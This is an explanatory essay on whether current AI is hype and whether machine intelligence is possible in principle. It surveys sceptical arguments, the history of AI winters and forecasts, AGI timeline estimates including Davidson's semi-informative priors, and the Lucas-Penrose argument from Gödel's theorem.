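# Is AI different from past technology hype, and does intelligence need something machines cannot have?

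## What is being claimed when people say AI is hype, or that machines can never think?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computing that tries to build systems able to do what people need intelligence for, such as holding a conversation, diagnosing an illness or writing a program. The field got its name in the mid-1950s and has since gone through several rounds of excitement and disappointment. The current round began when OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022. This round is based mostly on large language models (LLMs), which are neural networks that developers train on vast amounts of text to predict the next piece of text, and then usually train further on feedback and tasks. Several of the companies that build these models aim to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system that can do the full range of intellectual tasks people can do, about as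 well as people do them.

People often raise two doubts about this project. One is that AI is hype, meaning that it will not do what its promoters promise. People who say this often have in mind the consultancy Gartner's "hype cycle", a model in which inflated expectations give way to disillusion and then to steady use. The other is that machines can never think, because human intelligence depends on something no machine could have. Each claim can mean several things, and evidence for one meaning is often not evidence for another. For example, a crash in a chip maker's share price has no bearing on whether a computer could think.

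### How a large language model works

An LLM is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. Software cuts text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and the model takes a sequence of tokens and computes a probability for every token that could come next. In pre-training, developers run the model over trillions of tokens from web pages, books and computer code, while an algorithm repeatedly makes small adjustments to the parameters to make the real next token more probable. This training lowers the sum of −log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁) over all positions t, where p is the probability the model gave to the actual next token, xₜ. Nobody types in the rules of grammar or the capital of France, and if the model encodes such things, it is because they improved its predictions. In post-training, developers turn this text predictor into an assistant by training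 it further on sample conversations, people's ratings of its answers, and mathematics and programming problems whose answers a computer can check.

When someone types a question, the network computes probabilities for the next token. The software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the network again, repeating until the answer is complete. The parameters normally stay fixed, so the model keeps nothing from a conversation unless the surrounding software stores it and puts it back into the text. Since 2024 developers have also trained models to write out long stretches of working before they answer, which takes more computation and improves results on hard problems. They also connect models to tools. If the output contains a request to search the web or run a program, other software carries it out and adds the result to the text, and the model continues from there. Developers use the term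 "agent" for a system that works through a long task this way.

### Four claims that sound alike

The boldest sceptical claim is that AGI is impossible in principle, so no machine could ever have it, whatever the time, money or method. Landgrebe and Smith (2026) write in *Why machines will still not rule the world* that "no machine will ever achieve artificial general intelligence". Both are strict materialists and make no appeal to a soul. They argue that a human being is a complex system whose behaviour mathematics cannot capture, so nobody will ever obtain the model a computer would need to run.

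It is debatable whether this amounts to impossibility in principle. *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?* (2024), a reply to Landgrebe and Smith's earlier book, objects that they establish at most a practical impossibility given current mathematical techniques, and that a machine may not need a perfect model of a person. Landgrebe and Smith allow that a brain might be simulable in principle, but say the problem is the "in-practice unobtainability" of the models. They still belong in the strongest camp because they think the human mind could never produce the mathematics that would be needed.

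Other sceptics accept that a machine could think but deny that anyone will manage to build one. In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) accept for the sake of argument that human cognition is a form of computation, which makes a human-like machine possible in principle. They then argue that producing one by machine learning is intractable, meaning that it could be done in theory, but the time or resources needed grow too fast to be available as the problem gets larger. They support this with a theorem about an imaginary engineer, Dr. Ingenia, and conclude that anything built in the next few decades is astronomically unlikely to resemble a human mind. Critics dispute the theorem's relevance to real AI.

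Others claim that today's methods will not lead to human-level AI. The best-known proponent of this view is Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks and for years Meta's chief AI scientist. Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI* (2025) summarises a talk in which he called LLMs a "dead end" for human-level AI because they lack an understanding of the physical world, persistent memory, reasoning and planning. But he regards them as superhuman at translation and some coding, according to French Tech Journal's *LLM-pilled*. He also thinks human-level AI is possible. In an interview with Brown University (2026), he said that within five years, at the very best, researchers might be convinced they were on a good path towards it. Neither Landgrebe and Smith nor van Rooij and her colleagues could accept this forecast of slow progress by other means.

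The last claim is that AI companies are overvalued, meaning that their prices exceed what their future earnings will justify. The philosopher Luciano Floridi makes a version of this claim in a 2024 paper, *Why the AI Hype is Another Tech Bubble*. *Beyond the AI hype*, a briefing for policymakers from the Centre for Future Generations, cites Floridi when it lists the usual signs of a bubble, which include high valuations on little revenue. Around the start of 2025, by the briefing's figures, software companies in general were valued at about 12 times their yearly revenue, AI startups at about 30 times and OpenAI at about 46 times. A high multiple can mean that buyers are overpaying or that they expect sales to grow a great deal. The briefing concludes that some startups are probably overpriced but that the wider industry is on firmer ground.

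If AGI is impossible in principle, then it is also unattainable in practice and by current methods, but the reverse does not follow, as LeCun's position shows. Whether AGI is possible is also a separate question from whether AI companies are overvalued. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, welcomes bubbles ("May the bubbles continue") because they bring capital into new infrastructure, yet he called AI "underhyped" in the same conversation, which the London Institute for Mathematical Sciences' *AI's double bubble trouble* reports. Edwards (2025), in *Tech execs admit AI is a bubble*, also found technology executives who acknowledged a bubble and were fairly happy about it. Someone could just as consistently believe that AGI will never exist and still buy the shares, since software can earn a great deal without being generally intelligent. Landgrebe and Smith, for example, describe LLMs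 as very effective in software engineering when people review the output carefully.

### Intelligence, understanding and consciousness

These claims depend on what "intelligent" means. Intelligence here means how well a system does the things people use their minds for, and over how wide a range, including tasks that are new to it. Understanding is a grasp of what words or symbols mean. Consciousness is felt experience, which means there is something it is like to be the system. A pocket calculator does one narrow task well, but few people would say it understands or feels anything.

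Performance is the easiest of these to measure, but people still disagree about what level of performance counts as AGI. In *Unsocial Intelligence*, Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart drew up a taxonomy of AGI definitions because they found them so varied and based on such incompatible values. A writer for The Hinternet, an online magazine, first argued that AGI was impossible, taking it to mean a system that can perform any intellectual task a human can. After readers objected, the writer saw that AGI's defenders mean a system that can in principle *learn* any such task. Such a system could start without knowing Karakalpak, a language of Uzbekistan, as long as it could learn it. By contrast, Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* reports on an article by the philosopher Eddy Keming Chen and three colleagues, who hold that existing systems are already generally intelligent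 by reasonable standards, though they admit that any exact threshold is arbitrary.

Many famous arguments against machine intelligence do not address what machines can do. John Searle's Chinese room, a thought experiment about a man who follows rules for manipulating Chinese symbols without knowing Chinese, is about whether machines can understand. Landgrebe and Smith (2023), in *Why machines do not understand*, argue that machines will never have a will or consciousness. Even if they are right, a machine with neither might still prove theorems or run a company. The claim that such work requires a will or consciousness needs its own evidence. *Artificial Intelligence is stupid and causal reasoning won't fix it* (2020) concedes that engineers do not always need "deep understanding" in a device to make it do a job, and says it is needed only when people treat the machine as an agent or hold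 open-ended exchanges with it. But long open-ended conversation is itself a task, so anyone can test whether a machine without human-like understanding fails at it.

### Two meanings of "secret sauce"

People who think machines lack something sometimes call it the "secret sauce", a phrase with two different uses. One is for an ingredient of human intelligence that no machine could have. Jaeger (2023) proposes a biological one in *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*, arguing that living things manufacture themselves and can therefore set their own goals, while algorithms do neither. Others have proposed an immortal soul, or a physical process in the brain that no computer can imitate. Landgrebe and Smith's impossibility claim doesn't depend on any such ingredient, because they see the obstacle as modelling the whole organism.

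The other use comes from a debate in AI safety between the economist Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI. In that debate, the secret sauce is a small number of undiscovered insights that would be enough for AGI. Issawiki's *Secret sauce for intelligence*, a wiki entry on the dispute, collects the evidence each side has used. Supporters of the idea point out that humans came to far exceed chimpanzees in a short stretch of evolutionary time, and that the human genome holds only about 750 megabytes, which limits how much evolution can have built in. Hanson answered that most innovation, in both the economy and nature, consists of many small gains. Both men assumed that a machine could be generally intelligent, but they disagreed about how many discoveries remained and how suddenly the last of them might produce results. People could find and build a missing ingredient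 of this kind, but from here on, "secret sauce" means the ingredient that no machine could have.

### The objections Alan Turing answered in 1950

Most of the arguments for such an ingredient are older than the AI industry. Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, proposed to replace the question "Can machines think?", which he thought too meaningless to discuss, with a question about performance. In his imitation game an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Turing then went through nine objections:

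1. **Theological:** thinking belongs to the immortal soul, which God gave to people and not to machines.
2. **"Heads in the sand":** thinking machines would be too dreadful, so let us hope they cannot exist.
3. **Mathematical:** Gödel's theorem and related results show that for any given machine there are questions it cannot answer correctly.
4. **Consciousness:** a machine that writes a sonnet without feeling anything is no equal of a brain.
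5. **Various disabilities:** a machine will never do X, where X might be having a sense of humour, falling in love or enjoying strawberries and cream.
6. **Lady Lovelace's:** a computer originates nothing and does only what people know how to order it to do.
7. **Continuity in the nervous system:** nerves vary smoothly, while digital computers move in discrete steps.
8. **Informality of behaviour:** no set of rules could cover everything a person should do, so people are not machines.
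9. **Extrasensory perception:** a telepath could beat a computer at guessing cards.

Only the last objection, which appeals to telepathy, looks dated. Turing took it more seriously than most readers now would, because he believed the statistical evidence for telepathy was overwhelming. He suspected that many of the "never do X" claims were disguised forms of the argument from consciousness. He accepted that consciousness was mysterious, but didn't think anyone had to solve that mystery before settling how well a machine could play the imitation game. He said he was asking about "imaginable computers", not the machines of 1950, so his replies address whether machine intelligence is possible in principle. They are little help in judging whether a particular method will work. Turing also admitted that he had no very convincing positive arguments for his own view.

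### Guerzhoy's taxonomy of scepticism

Modern sceptics often make several objections in one paragraph. A passage in *Six Fallacies in Substituting Large Language Models for Human Participants* (2024) calls emotion and intuition "incomputable" so far, adds that replicating human cognition would be intractable even if it were computable, and ends with a comparison to Gödel's theorem. Each of these separate claims would need its own proof.

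*Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* (Guerzhoy, 2026), a workshop paper from the University of Toronto, uses the theory of computation to distinguish such claims. It covers only language models, and examines what each sceptic thinks prevents them from reaching human-level language. "Computable" here means computable by a Turing machine, the standard idealised model of a computer.

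| Type of argument | What the sceptic asserts about human-level language | An example Guerzhoy gives |
|---|---|---|
| Uncomputable | No Turing machine can generate it | Roger Penrose's argument from Gödel's theorem |
| Intractable | It is computable, but at a cost that grows out of reach | Fodor's argument that thinking requires solving the "frame problem", which is intractable in general |
| Unlearnable | It is computable at a bearable cost, but language models cannot learn it from any feasible amount of data | Van Rooij and colleagues' theorem |
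| Not representable | The network cannot encode the mechanism required | The "stochastic parrots" comparison of LLMs to n-gram models, which predict a word from the few before it |
| Category error | Producing language as people do is not computation at all | Emily Bender and Alexander Koller's claim that training on form alone cannot lead to meaning |

Guerzhoy's main finding is that surprisingly many of the arguments are about learnability, including some that sound more drastic. LeCun's argument is typical. He says that human-level systems need a world model, an internal representation of how things work that lets a system predict the results of actions, and that LLMs do not have one. But the universal approximation theorems show that a large enough neural network can approximate a very wide range of functions. A network could therefore presumably encode a world model, though it is unclear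 whether training on text would ever produce one.

The finding depends partly on Guerzhoy's method. His rule is to read a sceptic's claim that LLMs lack some mechanism as a claim about learnability unless there is reason not to, and he acknowledges that fitting informal arguments into formal categories loses nuance. The rule is still reasonable. Landgrebe and Smith, whom he does not classify, concede that networks' capacity to represent functions "is not the bottleneck", but deny that anyone could learn the right function from data, or even specify it.

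Guerzhoy also finds that even the arguments he can formalise are far from provable, usually because cognitive science cannot yet define the human ability precisely enough, or because the known theorems describe the hardest cases of a problem rather than typical ones. He raises a further difficulty for physicalists, who hold that the mind is wholly the product of physical processes. Arguments from intractability generally assume that P ≠ NP, the widely believed but unproven conjecture that some problems whose solutions are quick to check are not quick to solve. Yet physical processes on Earth did produce creatures that speak. A physicalist who thinks that no physical process could do this with feasible resources must either doubt the conjecture or believe that something exponentially unlikely happened here. This is an objection to the claim that no physical process can achieve human-level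 language. It has less force against van Rooij and her colleagues, because the method they rule out is training on records of human behaviour, and evolution did not produce people that way.

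## What does the record of AI forecasts show?

Some doubts about AI rest on its history. Researchers and journalists have forecast human-level machines since the 1950s. The forecast dates have passed, and funding and interest collapsed afterwards on two occasions. People in the field call such a collapse an "AI winter". The linguist Emily Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, points out that this phrase reflects the point of view of AI's proponents. Researchers kept working on practical problems such as speech and translation during the winters, often without calling it AI.

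### The perceptron, machine translation and the first winter

In 1958 the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt presented the perceptron, a simple neural network that adjusted the strength of its connections with experience. The New York Times called it the embryo of a computer that would one day "walk, talk, see, write, reproduce itself and be conscious of its existence", according to Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*.

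A perceptron multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results and outputs 1 if the total exceeds a threshold, or 0 otherwise. In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published proofs that a perceptron with one layer of adjustable weights cannot compute certain simple functions. The best-known example is the function that outputs 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. If the weights are w₁ and w₂ and the threshold is t, then t ≥ 0, because the output must be 0 when both inputs are 0. The output must be 1 when only one input is 1, so w₁ > t and w₂ > t. But then w₁ + w₂ > 2t ≥ t, so the perceptron wrongly outputs 1 when both inputs are 1. Networks with more layers do not have this limit, but researchers had no widely used way of training them until the 1980s.

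Other researchers expected to succeed with hand-written rules. Herbert Simon, who had co-written some of the first AI programs, predicted in 1965 that within twenty years machines would be able to do "any work a man can do". Minsky wrote in 1967 that the problem of creating AI would be substantially solved within a generation. In 1970 Life magazine quoted him as saying that a machine with the general intelligence of an average person was three to eight years away, though he later disputed the quotation.

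The programs of the time solved small puzzles but failed on larger ones. A program that has ten options at each step and must look twenty steps ahead would have to consider 10²⁰ sequences, far too many to search. Each extra step multiplies that number by ten. Researchers call this growth the combinatorial explosion, and because of it, faster computers helped less than people had hoped.

After a 1954 demonstration in which an IBM computer translated a few dozen Russian sentences, one of its organisers said that machine translation might be a reality in three to five years. The problem this time was that many words are ambiguous, and grammar alone does not settle which meaning is right. The philosopher Yehoshua Bar-Hillel gave the example "The box was in the pen", which a reader understands by knowing that a box fits in a child's playpen but not in a writing pen. In 1966 ALPAC, a committee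 advising the US government, concluded that machine translation was slower, less accurate and more expensive than human translation, and federal agencies cut most of their support for it.

The mathematician James Lighthill reviewed AI for Britain's Science Research Council and concluded in his 1973 report that no part of the field had achieved the major impact its researchers promised. He blamed the combinatorial explosion in particular. Public funding then ended at most British universities. Bender dates the end of the first burst of American and British funding to the ALPAC and Lighthill reports, which both described great enthusiasm and poor results.

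### Expert systems, the Fifth Generation and the second winter

Funding returned in the 1980s for expert systems, programs that stored a specialist's knowledge as rules. For an early system in the 1970s, researchers asked doctors how they recognised bacterial infections and turned the answers into hundreds of if-then rules. Vendors promised companies that expert systems could capture the judgement of their scarcest staff. Some systems paid for themselves. The computer maker Digital Equipment Corporation used one to check customers' orders, which saved it millions of dollars a year.

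As Transformer notes, the method left out any expertise that the doctors could not put into words. Adding more rules did not fix this. Large rule sets were also costly to update, and the programs could fail badly on cases their developers hadn't foreseen. Many firms ran them on expensive specialised computers called Lisp machines, but around 1987 cheaper general-purpose workstations caught up and the market for Lisp machines collapsed. The US military's research agency, DARPA, cut its AI spending at about the same time.

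Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry launched the Fifth Generation project in 1982 to produce, over ten years, computers that could hold a conversation, translate, interpret pictures and reason like an expert. To do this, its engineers built parallel machines that ran logical inference quickly. But ordinary processors improved so fast that the special hardware lost its advantage, and fast inference did not supply the everyday knowledge that conversation needs. The project wound down in the early 1990s without reaching its most ambitious goals.

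### Armstrong and Sotala's count of dated predictions

Famous failed forecasts are a poor sample because people remember them for being embarrassing. In *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012), Armstrong and Sotala used a database of 257 AI predictions going back to 1950, of which 95 gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each of these 95 to a single year, taking the midpoint when the forecaster had given a range.

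The predicted dates varied widely, and gaps of fifty years between them were common. But many forecasters expected AI in about the same number of years, whenever they were writing. Of the 62 predictions that the authors classed as expert, 21 (34%) put AI 16 to 25 years away, as did 13 of the 33 others (39%). The fifteen predictions that had failed by 2012 showed much the same pattern. The authors also tested the joke that forecasters expect AI just in time to save them from death. It did not hold up, because only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the forecaster's expected end of life.

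Armstrong and Sotala's most quoted finding, that experts did no better than laypeople, rests on a mistake. In *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, Grace (2016) noticed that their public spreadsheet had no column for experts. They had apparently misread a column recording how someone reached a prediction, in which "expert authority" was one possible entry. As a result, the same people appeared in both groups, including the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the roboticist Rodney Brooks. Armstrong and Sotala agreed that this was an error.

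Armstrong then regrouped the predictions by the forecaster's background. Among people working specifically on AGI, 54% of predictions put it 10 to 25 years away, compared with 27% among other AI researchers, 47% among futurists and 13% among everyone else. Half of the predictions in the last group were for more than 75 years ahead. The groups differ, although each contains few predictions. The clustering is weaker but still present in every group except the last.

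The database is also biased towards early dates. According to AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions*, this is because optimists are more likely to become AI experts and optimistic predictions are more likely to be published. A survey by the AI researcher Donald Michie in the early 1970s suggests how large this bias can be. He surveyed about ten times as many people as are known to have made public predictions before 1980, and most of the computer scientists who answered did not expect human-level AI by 2014. The database appears to count his whole survey as one prediction. The confident predictions of that period were therefore not the consensus of the field.

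### Forecasts that were too slow

More recent forecasters have often underestimated AI progress, at least on specific tests. In 2021 the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt commissioned professional forecasters to predict scores on MATH, a set of school competition problems on which the best model then scored about 7%. They expected roughly 13% by June 2022 and about 50% by 2025. Google's Minerva model reached 50% in June 2022, three years earlier than they predicted.

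In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a forecasting tournament for subject experts and "superforecasters", people who had forecast exceptionally well on other questions. It asked them when an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school pupils. The median superforecaster said 2035 and the median expert 2030. The superforecasters put the chance of it happening by 2025 at about 2%, and the experts at about 9%. In July 2025 systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI both reached a gold-medal score.

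A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks used to score AI systems. It is much narrower than general intelligence, and developers can aim at it directly, so these results don't mean that AGI forecasts are also too slow. The results do show that people don't always expect too much of AI. The superforecasters did worse here than the specialists, despite their good record in other fields.

### Current forecasts

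The research group AI Impacts, which also published the page on prediction accuracy, runs the largest regular survey. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on a Hungarian financial news site, describes the latest round, which AI Impacts carried out in December 2024 and published in September 2026. The group invited almost 20,000 researchers who had published at six leading venues. About 10% replied, and the analysis covers 1,580 of them.

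Respondents to the survey estimate when "high-level machine intelligence" will arrive, meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people. This is a higher bar than most definitions of AGI. Respondents gave it a 50% chance of arriving by 2061 in the 2016 survey, by 2059 in 2022, by 2047 in 2023 and by 2042 in the latest. The distance fell from 45 years to 18, so the forecast has not stayed a constant twenty years away, though 18 years is within Armstrong and Sotala's cluster.

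When AI Impacts asked instead when every *occupation* could be automated, the 50% date was 2098, 56 years later than the date for machines outdoing people at every task. Machines that outdo people at every task should be able to do every job, so the gap is hard to explain by the respondents' beliefs about technology. The researchers do not know the reason, but suggest that differences in the questions' definitions and wording played a part. They also think the sample has too few people from the leading AI companies, which publish less than they used to.

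The Forecasting Research Institute also misworded a result from its expert panel, according to a comment under *Introducing LEAP*, the panel's announcement. It had presented a forecast of the panel's own future opinion as the probability of a scenario. In the corrected version, the average expert expects 23% of panellists to say, by 2030, that AI has most closely followed the "rapid" scenario. An expert could be certain that 23% will say this and still think the rapid scenario very unlikely.

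The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, expects much faster change. Its 2025 scenario, *AI 2027*, described AI systems automating AI research and reaching superhuman ability in 2027. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that progress on the scenario's quantitative predictions had run at about 65% of the predicted pace, an estimate later raised to about 75%. In April 2026, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead nevertheless moved their forecasts for automated coding earlier (*Q1 2026 Timelines Update*). Kokotajlo's median went from late 2029 to mid-2028.

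In November 2026 the group revised its forecast again. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027, barring a deliberate slowdown. They mean, roughly, AI that a company would choose over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had previously given this a 50% chance before 2029. They changed their minds because METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimated that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as its historical rate, with AI probably causing most of the speed-up. The new forecast depends heavily on this estimate, which is uncertain. METR's range was 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate.

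The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agreed that forecasts should move earlier but put the chance of such a researcher in 2027 below 50%. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that data from inside OpenAI and Google show that AI does far less on real work than the group's forecasts imply.

Researchers don't agree on whether AGI is still to come. In an October 2026 poll of 103 researchers by the news site Cybernews, reported in Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, 22% said it already existed and 4% said nobody could ever build it. The poll is small, but it shows why a single "expert date" is not very useful. The definitions behind all these figures also differ, so the dates don't all refer to the same thing.

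### "Earlier forecasts failed, so this one will"

This argument uses past forecasts as a reference class, a set of earlier cases similar enough to judge a new one by. But until a predicted event happens, every forecast whose date has passed has failed, whether the event is a year away or will never happen, so a list of missed dates doesn't show which is true.

The record suggests that forecasters did not know how far away AI was. If those in 1965, 1985 and 2005 were all inclined to say "about twenty years", their confidence came from something else. Armstrong and Sotala point out that people become good at judgements when they get quick feedback on repeated tasks, and forecasters of AGI get almost none. They advise widening the uncertainty around any date, which means allowing for earlier dates as well as later ones.

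An old failure counts more against a new forecast if both rest on the same reasoning. The AI Futures Project has several series of measurements to extend, which Simon lacked, and it makes interim predictions that others can check. Armstrong and Sotala recommend this kind of method, but they also distinguish progress by "grind", steady work that people can predict fairly well, from progress that needs new insights, which they can't predict well. Many older forecasters assumed that AI would arrive once computers matched the brain's speed, but never showed that speed was enough. A forecaster who extends today's trends to AGI has to show that getting there needs no new insight. In the Cybernews poll, 52% of researchers thought that AGI would require a fundamental breakthrough.

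### A worked example

The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace asked how confident someone should be that the sun will rise tomorrow if they know only that it has risen on every previous day. Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, applied Laplace's answer to AGI to put a number on what decades of failure imply. He defined AGI as software that does virtually any cognitive task as well as any human and as cheaply.

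Laplace's rule of succession can be used to estimate the chance of AGI from the number of years research has failed to produce it. The rule treats each year as a trial with the same unknown chance of success, and assumes at the outset that every value of that chance from 0 to 1 is equally likely. After n failures, the chance of success is 1/(n + 2) in the next year and k/(n + k + 1) within the next k years. AI research is usually dated from a 1956 workshop at Dartmouth College, so by 2020 there had been 64 failed years. The chance of AGI in the 16 years to 2036 is then 16/81, or about 20%.

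Davidson does not believe this figure. Laplace's rule implies that in 1956 there was a 50% chance of AGI within a year and a 91% chance within ten, when ambitious research projects rarely succeed at once. He therefore replaces the 50% with a lower starting chance of 1/N. With his preferred setting for how quickly failures reduce the estimate, the chance over the next k years becomes k/(N + n + k − 1), and Laplace's rule is the case where N = 2. This formula gives the following chances of AGI by 2036, as judged in 2020:

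| Chance of success in the first year | Counting from 1800 | Counting from 1956 | Counting from 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 (Laplace) | 6.8% | 19.8% | 43.2% |
| 1 in 100 | 4.8% | 8.9% | 11.9% |
| 1 in 300 | 3.0% | 4.2% | 4.8% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.3% | 1.5% | 1.5% |

The start dates mark the industrial revolution, the Dartmouth workshop and the time when computing power comparable to the brain's became affordable. Under Laplace's rule, the choice of start date changes the answer sixfold. With a more realistic starting chance, the start date matters much less, and the answer depends most on the starting chance itself.

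That chance depends on the reference class. If AGI belongs with ambitious technologies that a serious field is trying to build, the record is encouraging. Davidson lists 11 examples, with a median completion time of 75 years. He also uses invented figures to show how the estimate changes with the class. If a quarter of hard computer science problems were solved within 20 years, the starting chance would be about 1 in 60. If inventions that could automate as much work as AGI appeared less than once a century, it should be below 1 in 100. Davidson settles on 1 in 300, considers anything from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 reasonable, and calls his arguments for this range fairly weak.

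The estimate also depends on the choice to count trials in years. Research effort and computing power were growing quickly, so counting by either one puts many more trials in the years before 2036. Davidson's central estimate rises from 4% to 8% if he counts researchers' working years and to 15% if he counts computing power. He combines the approaches to reach 8%, with a plausible range of 1% to 18%.

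A reader commenting on *Grokking semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, which explains the method, called the method useless because building AGI has no clear "first trial". Davidson accepts that a constant yearly chance is unrealistic, but argues that his inputs affect the results far more than this assumption does. By design, the method also leaves out everything AI systems can do. Its 8% estimate is a starting point from 2021, to be adjusted for later evidence.

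### Why a missed date is weak evidence of impossibility

The same formula shows how much 64 years of failure should raise the probability that AGI is impossible. In his central case, Davidson starts with a 10% chance that it is. The probability of 64 years of failure is 82% (299/363) if AGI is possible and the starting chance is 1 in 300, compared with 100% if AGI is impossible. Because these two probabilities are so close, the failures raise the chance that AGI is impossible only to about 12%.

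With Laplace's starting chance of 1 in 2, the probability of 64 failures is 1 in 65, and the same 10% rises to 88%. So the missed dates are strong evidence only for someone who had been sure of quick success, and that person has good reason to doubt the original expectation first. Someone who always thought the job might take centuries learns very little from them. Davidson similarly concludes that a person could put the chance of AGI by 2036 much below 5% only if they had believed, before the research began, that it would probably take hundreds or thousands of years.

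The AI winters also had specific causes, such as the limits of single-layer networks or rules that left out what experts could not express. The failure of these methods does not show that others would fail. Minsky and Papert's proof was correct, but it did not cover networks with more layers, and the language models that now hold conversations are many-layered descendants of Rosenblatt's perceptron.

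## Does Gödel's theorem or quantum physics show that the mind is not a machine?

Unlike a run of missed forecasts, a mathematical proof could show that machine intelligence is impossible. The best-known attempt at such a proof starts from a theorem that the logician Kurt Gödel published in 1931. Turing answered an early version of the argument in 1950, as the "mathematical" objection on his list. The philosopher John Lucas gave the argument its classic form in 1961, and the physicist Roger Penrose revived it in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and *Shadows of the Mind* (1994). He went on to argue that the brain must use physics that no computer can simulate.

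### What Gödel proved

A formal system is a set of axioms and rules for deriving further statements from them. Gödel's first incompleteness theorem applies to any formal system that meets three conditions. The system must be consistent, meaning it never proves both a statement and its negation. A machine must be able to list the system's axioms and apply its rules. The system must also contain enough arithmetic, roughly the addition and multiplication of whole numbers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems* explains that any such system has statements in its own language that it can neither prove nor disprove.

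Gödel built a statement of arithmetic, G, that amounts to "F cannot prove this statement". If F proved G, it could also prove that this proof exists, because F includes enough arithmetic to check it. F would then also prove that G is false, which would make F inconsistent. So a consistent F cannot prove G, and since that is what G means, G is true.

Gödel also proved, in his second theorem, that a consistent system of this kind cannot prove its own consistency. The logician Solomon Feferman points out in *Penrose’s Gödelian argument* that G is true if and only if F is consistent, and that ordinary arithmetic is enough to prove this. So anyone who claims to know that G is true is also claiming to know that F is consistent.

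### Lucas's argument

Lucas (1961), in *Minds, Machines and Goedel*, argued as follows:

1. A machine has a finite number of parts, so it has a definite number of types of operation and of built-in assumptions.
2. Someone could write the assumptions down as axioms and the operations as rules. Whatever the machine produces as true is then a theorem of some formal system.
3. If the machine is consistent and can do arithmetic, there is a statement G that it cannot produce as true.
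4. A person who follows Gödel's reasoning can see that G is true.
5. The machine is therefore not a complete model of the person's mind, and the same goes for every other machine.

An engineer could add G to the machine's axioms, but the result would be a different machine with its own Gödel statement. Lucas also considered a machine programmed to keep adding these statements forever. It would still follow a finite rule, and a person who took that rule into account could find a statement the machine could not prove.

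Turing had said that a person who catches out one machine in this way scores only a "petty triumph", because other machines could answer the same question. Lucas replied that someone who thinks the mind is a machine must say which machine, and that any machine they name will fail on its own Gödel statement. He was not asking whether people were cleverer than machines, and he granted that machines were better at some things and that the question they failed on was rather trivial.

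Lucas's conclusion is narrower than it first appears. He thought that engineers could build a machine to copy any single piece of intelligent behaviour, but that no single machine could copy all of it. He also allowed that a sufficiently complex device made of "valves and relays" might answer its own Gödel question correctly. He wrote that its makers would then have created a mind, and that it would no longer count as a machine. Most people would call such a device an artificial general intelligence.

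### Does anyone know that the system is consistent?

Step 4 is the weak point. Gödel's theorem shows only that *if* the machine is consistent, then G is true, and the machine can prove that too. The philosopher Hilary Putnam made this objection in 1960 to Ernest Nagel and James Newman's earlier version of the argument. To conclude that G itself is true, a person has to know that the machine is consistent, which may be easy for a short list of axioms but not for a system as complicated as a brain.

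Koellner (2018), in *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, I*, gives an example of how hard it can be to tell whether a formal system is consistent. The system is ordinary arithmetic with the Riemann Hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, added as an axiom. If the conjecture is false, a finite calculation can show that it is, and the system will contradict itself. The system is therefore consistent only if the conjecture is true. Anyone who could see at a glance that it was consistent would have solved a problem with a million-dollar prize. Anyone who claims that people can do this for every system is assuming from the start that people can do what no machine can.

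Gödel himself concluded only that either the human mind surpasses every finite machine or there are mathematical problems that no human proof could ever settle. He believed that the mind does surpass machines, but did not think he had proved it. He said that if a machine did match human mathematics, people could not know both which machine it was and that it worked correctly.

Koellner tested the argument in a formal framework that makes generous assumptions about the mind. Its idealised mathematician knows every truth of elementary logic, never knows anything false and knows whatever it knows. Gödel's either-or conclusion is provable there. The logicians William Reinhardt and Timothy Carlson established what happens to three versions of the claim that the mind is a machine:

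| Claim about the idealised mathematician | Result in this framework |
|---|---|
| Some machine produces exactly the same mathematics | Consistent |
| The mathematician knows that some machine does | Consistent |
| There is a particular machine that the mathematician knows to be the match | Contradictory |

So people could be machines, and could even know it, as long as they did not know which machines they were. Koellner suspects that Lucas and Penrose mistook a refutation of the contradictory claim for a refutation of the other two. His results mean that Lucas needs some further assumption. They do not show that the mind is a machine, and they concern only the mathematics that an idealised mind could produce.

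Lucas answered that Gödel's second theorem forbids only a formal proof of consistency inside the system, and that a mind can give informal reasons from outside it. He also argued that people must assume they are consistent in order to think at all, and that they can resolve to remove any contradiction they find. This is a sensible way to reason, but people who resolve to correct their mistakes still don't know that none remain. Lucas himself mentions that informal set theory seemed obvious until logicians found contradictions in it.

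### Fallible people and fallible machines

Turing gave another reply in a 1947 lecture. He said the theorems imply that a machine cannot be both infallible and fully intelligent, but place no limit on the intelligence of a machine that sometimes makes mistakes. People make mistakes too, so he thought it unfair to require that a machine never does.

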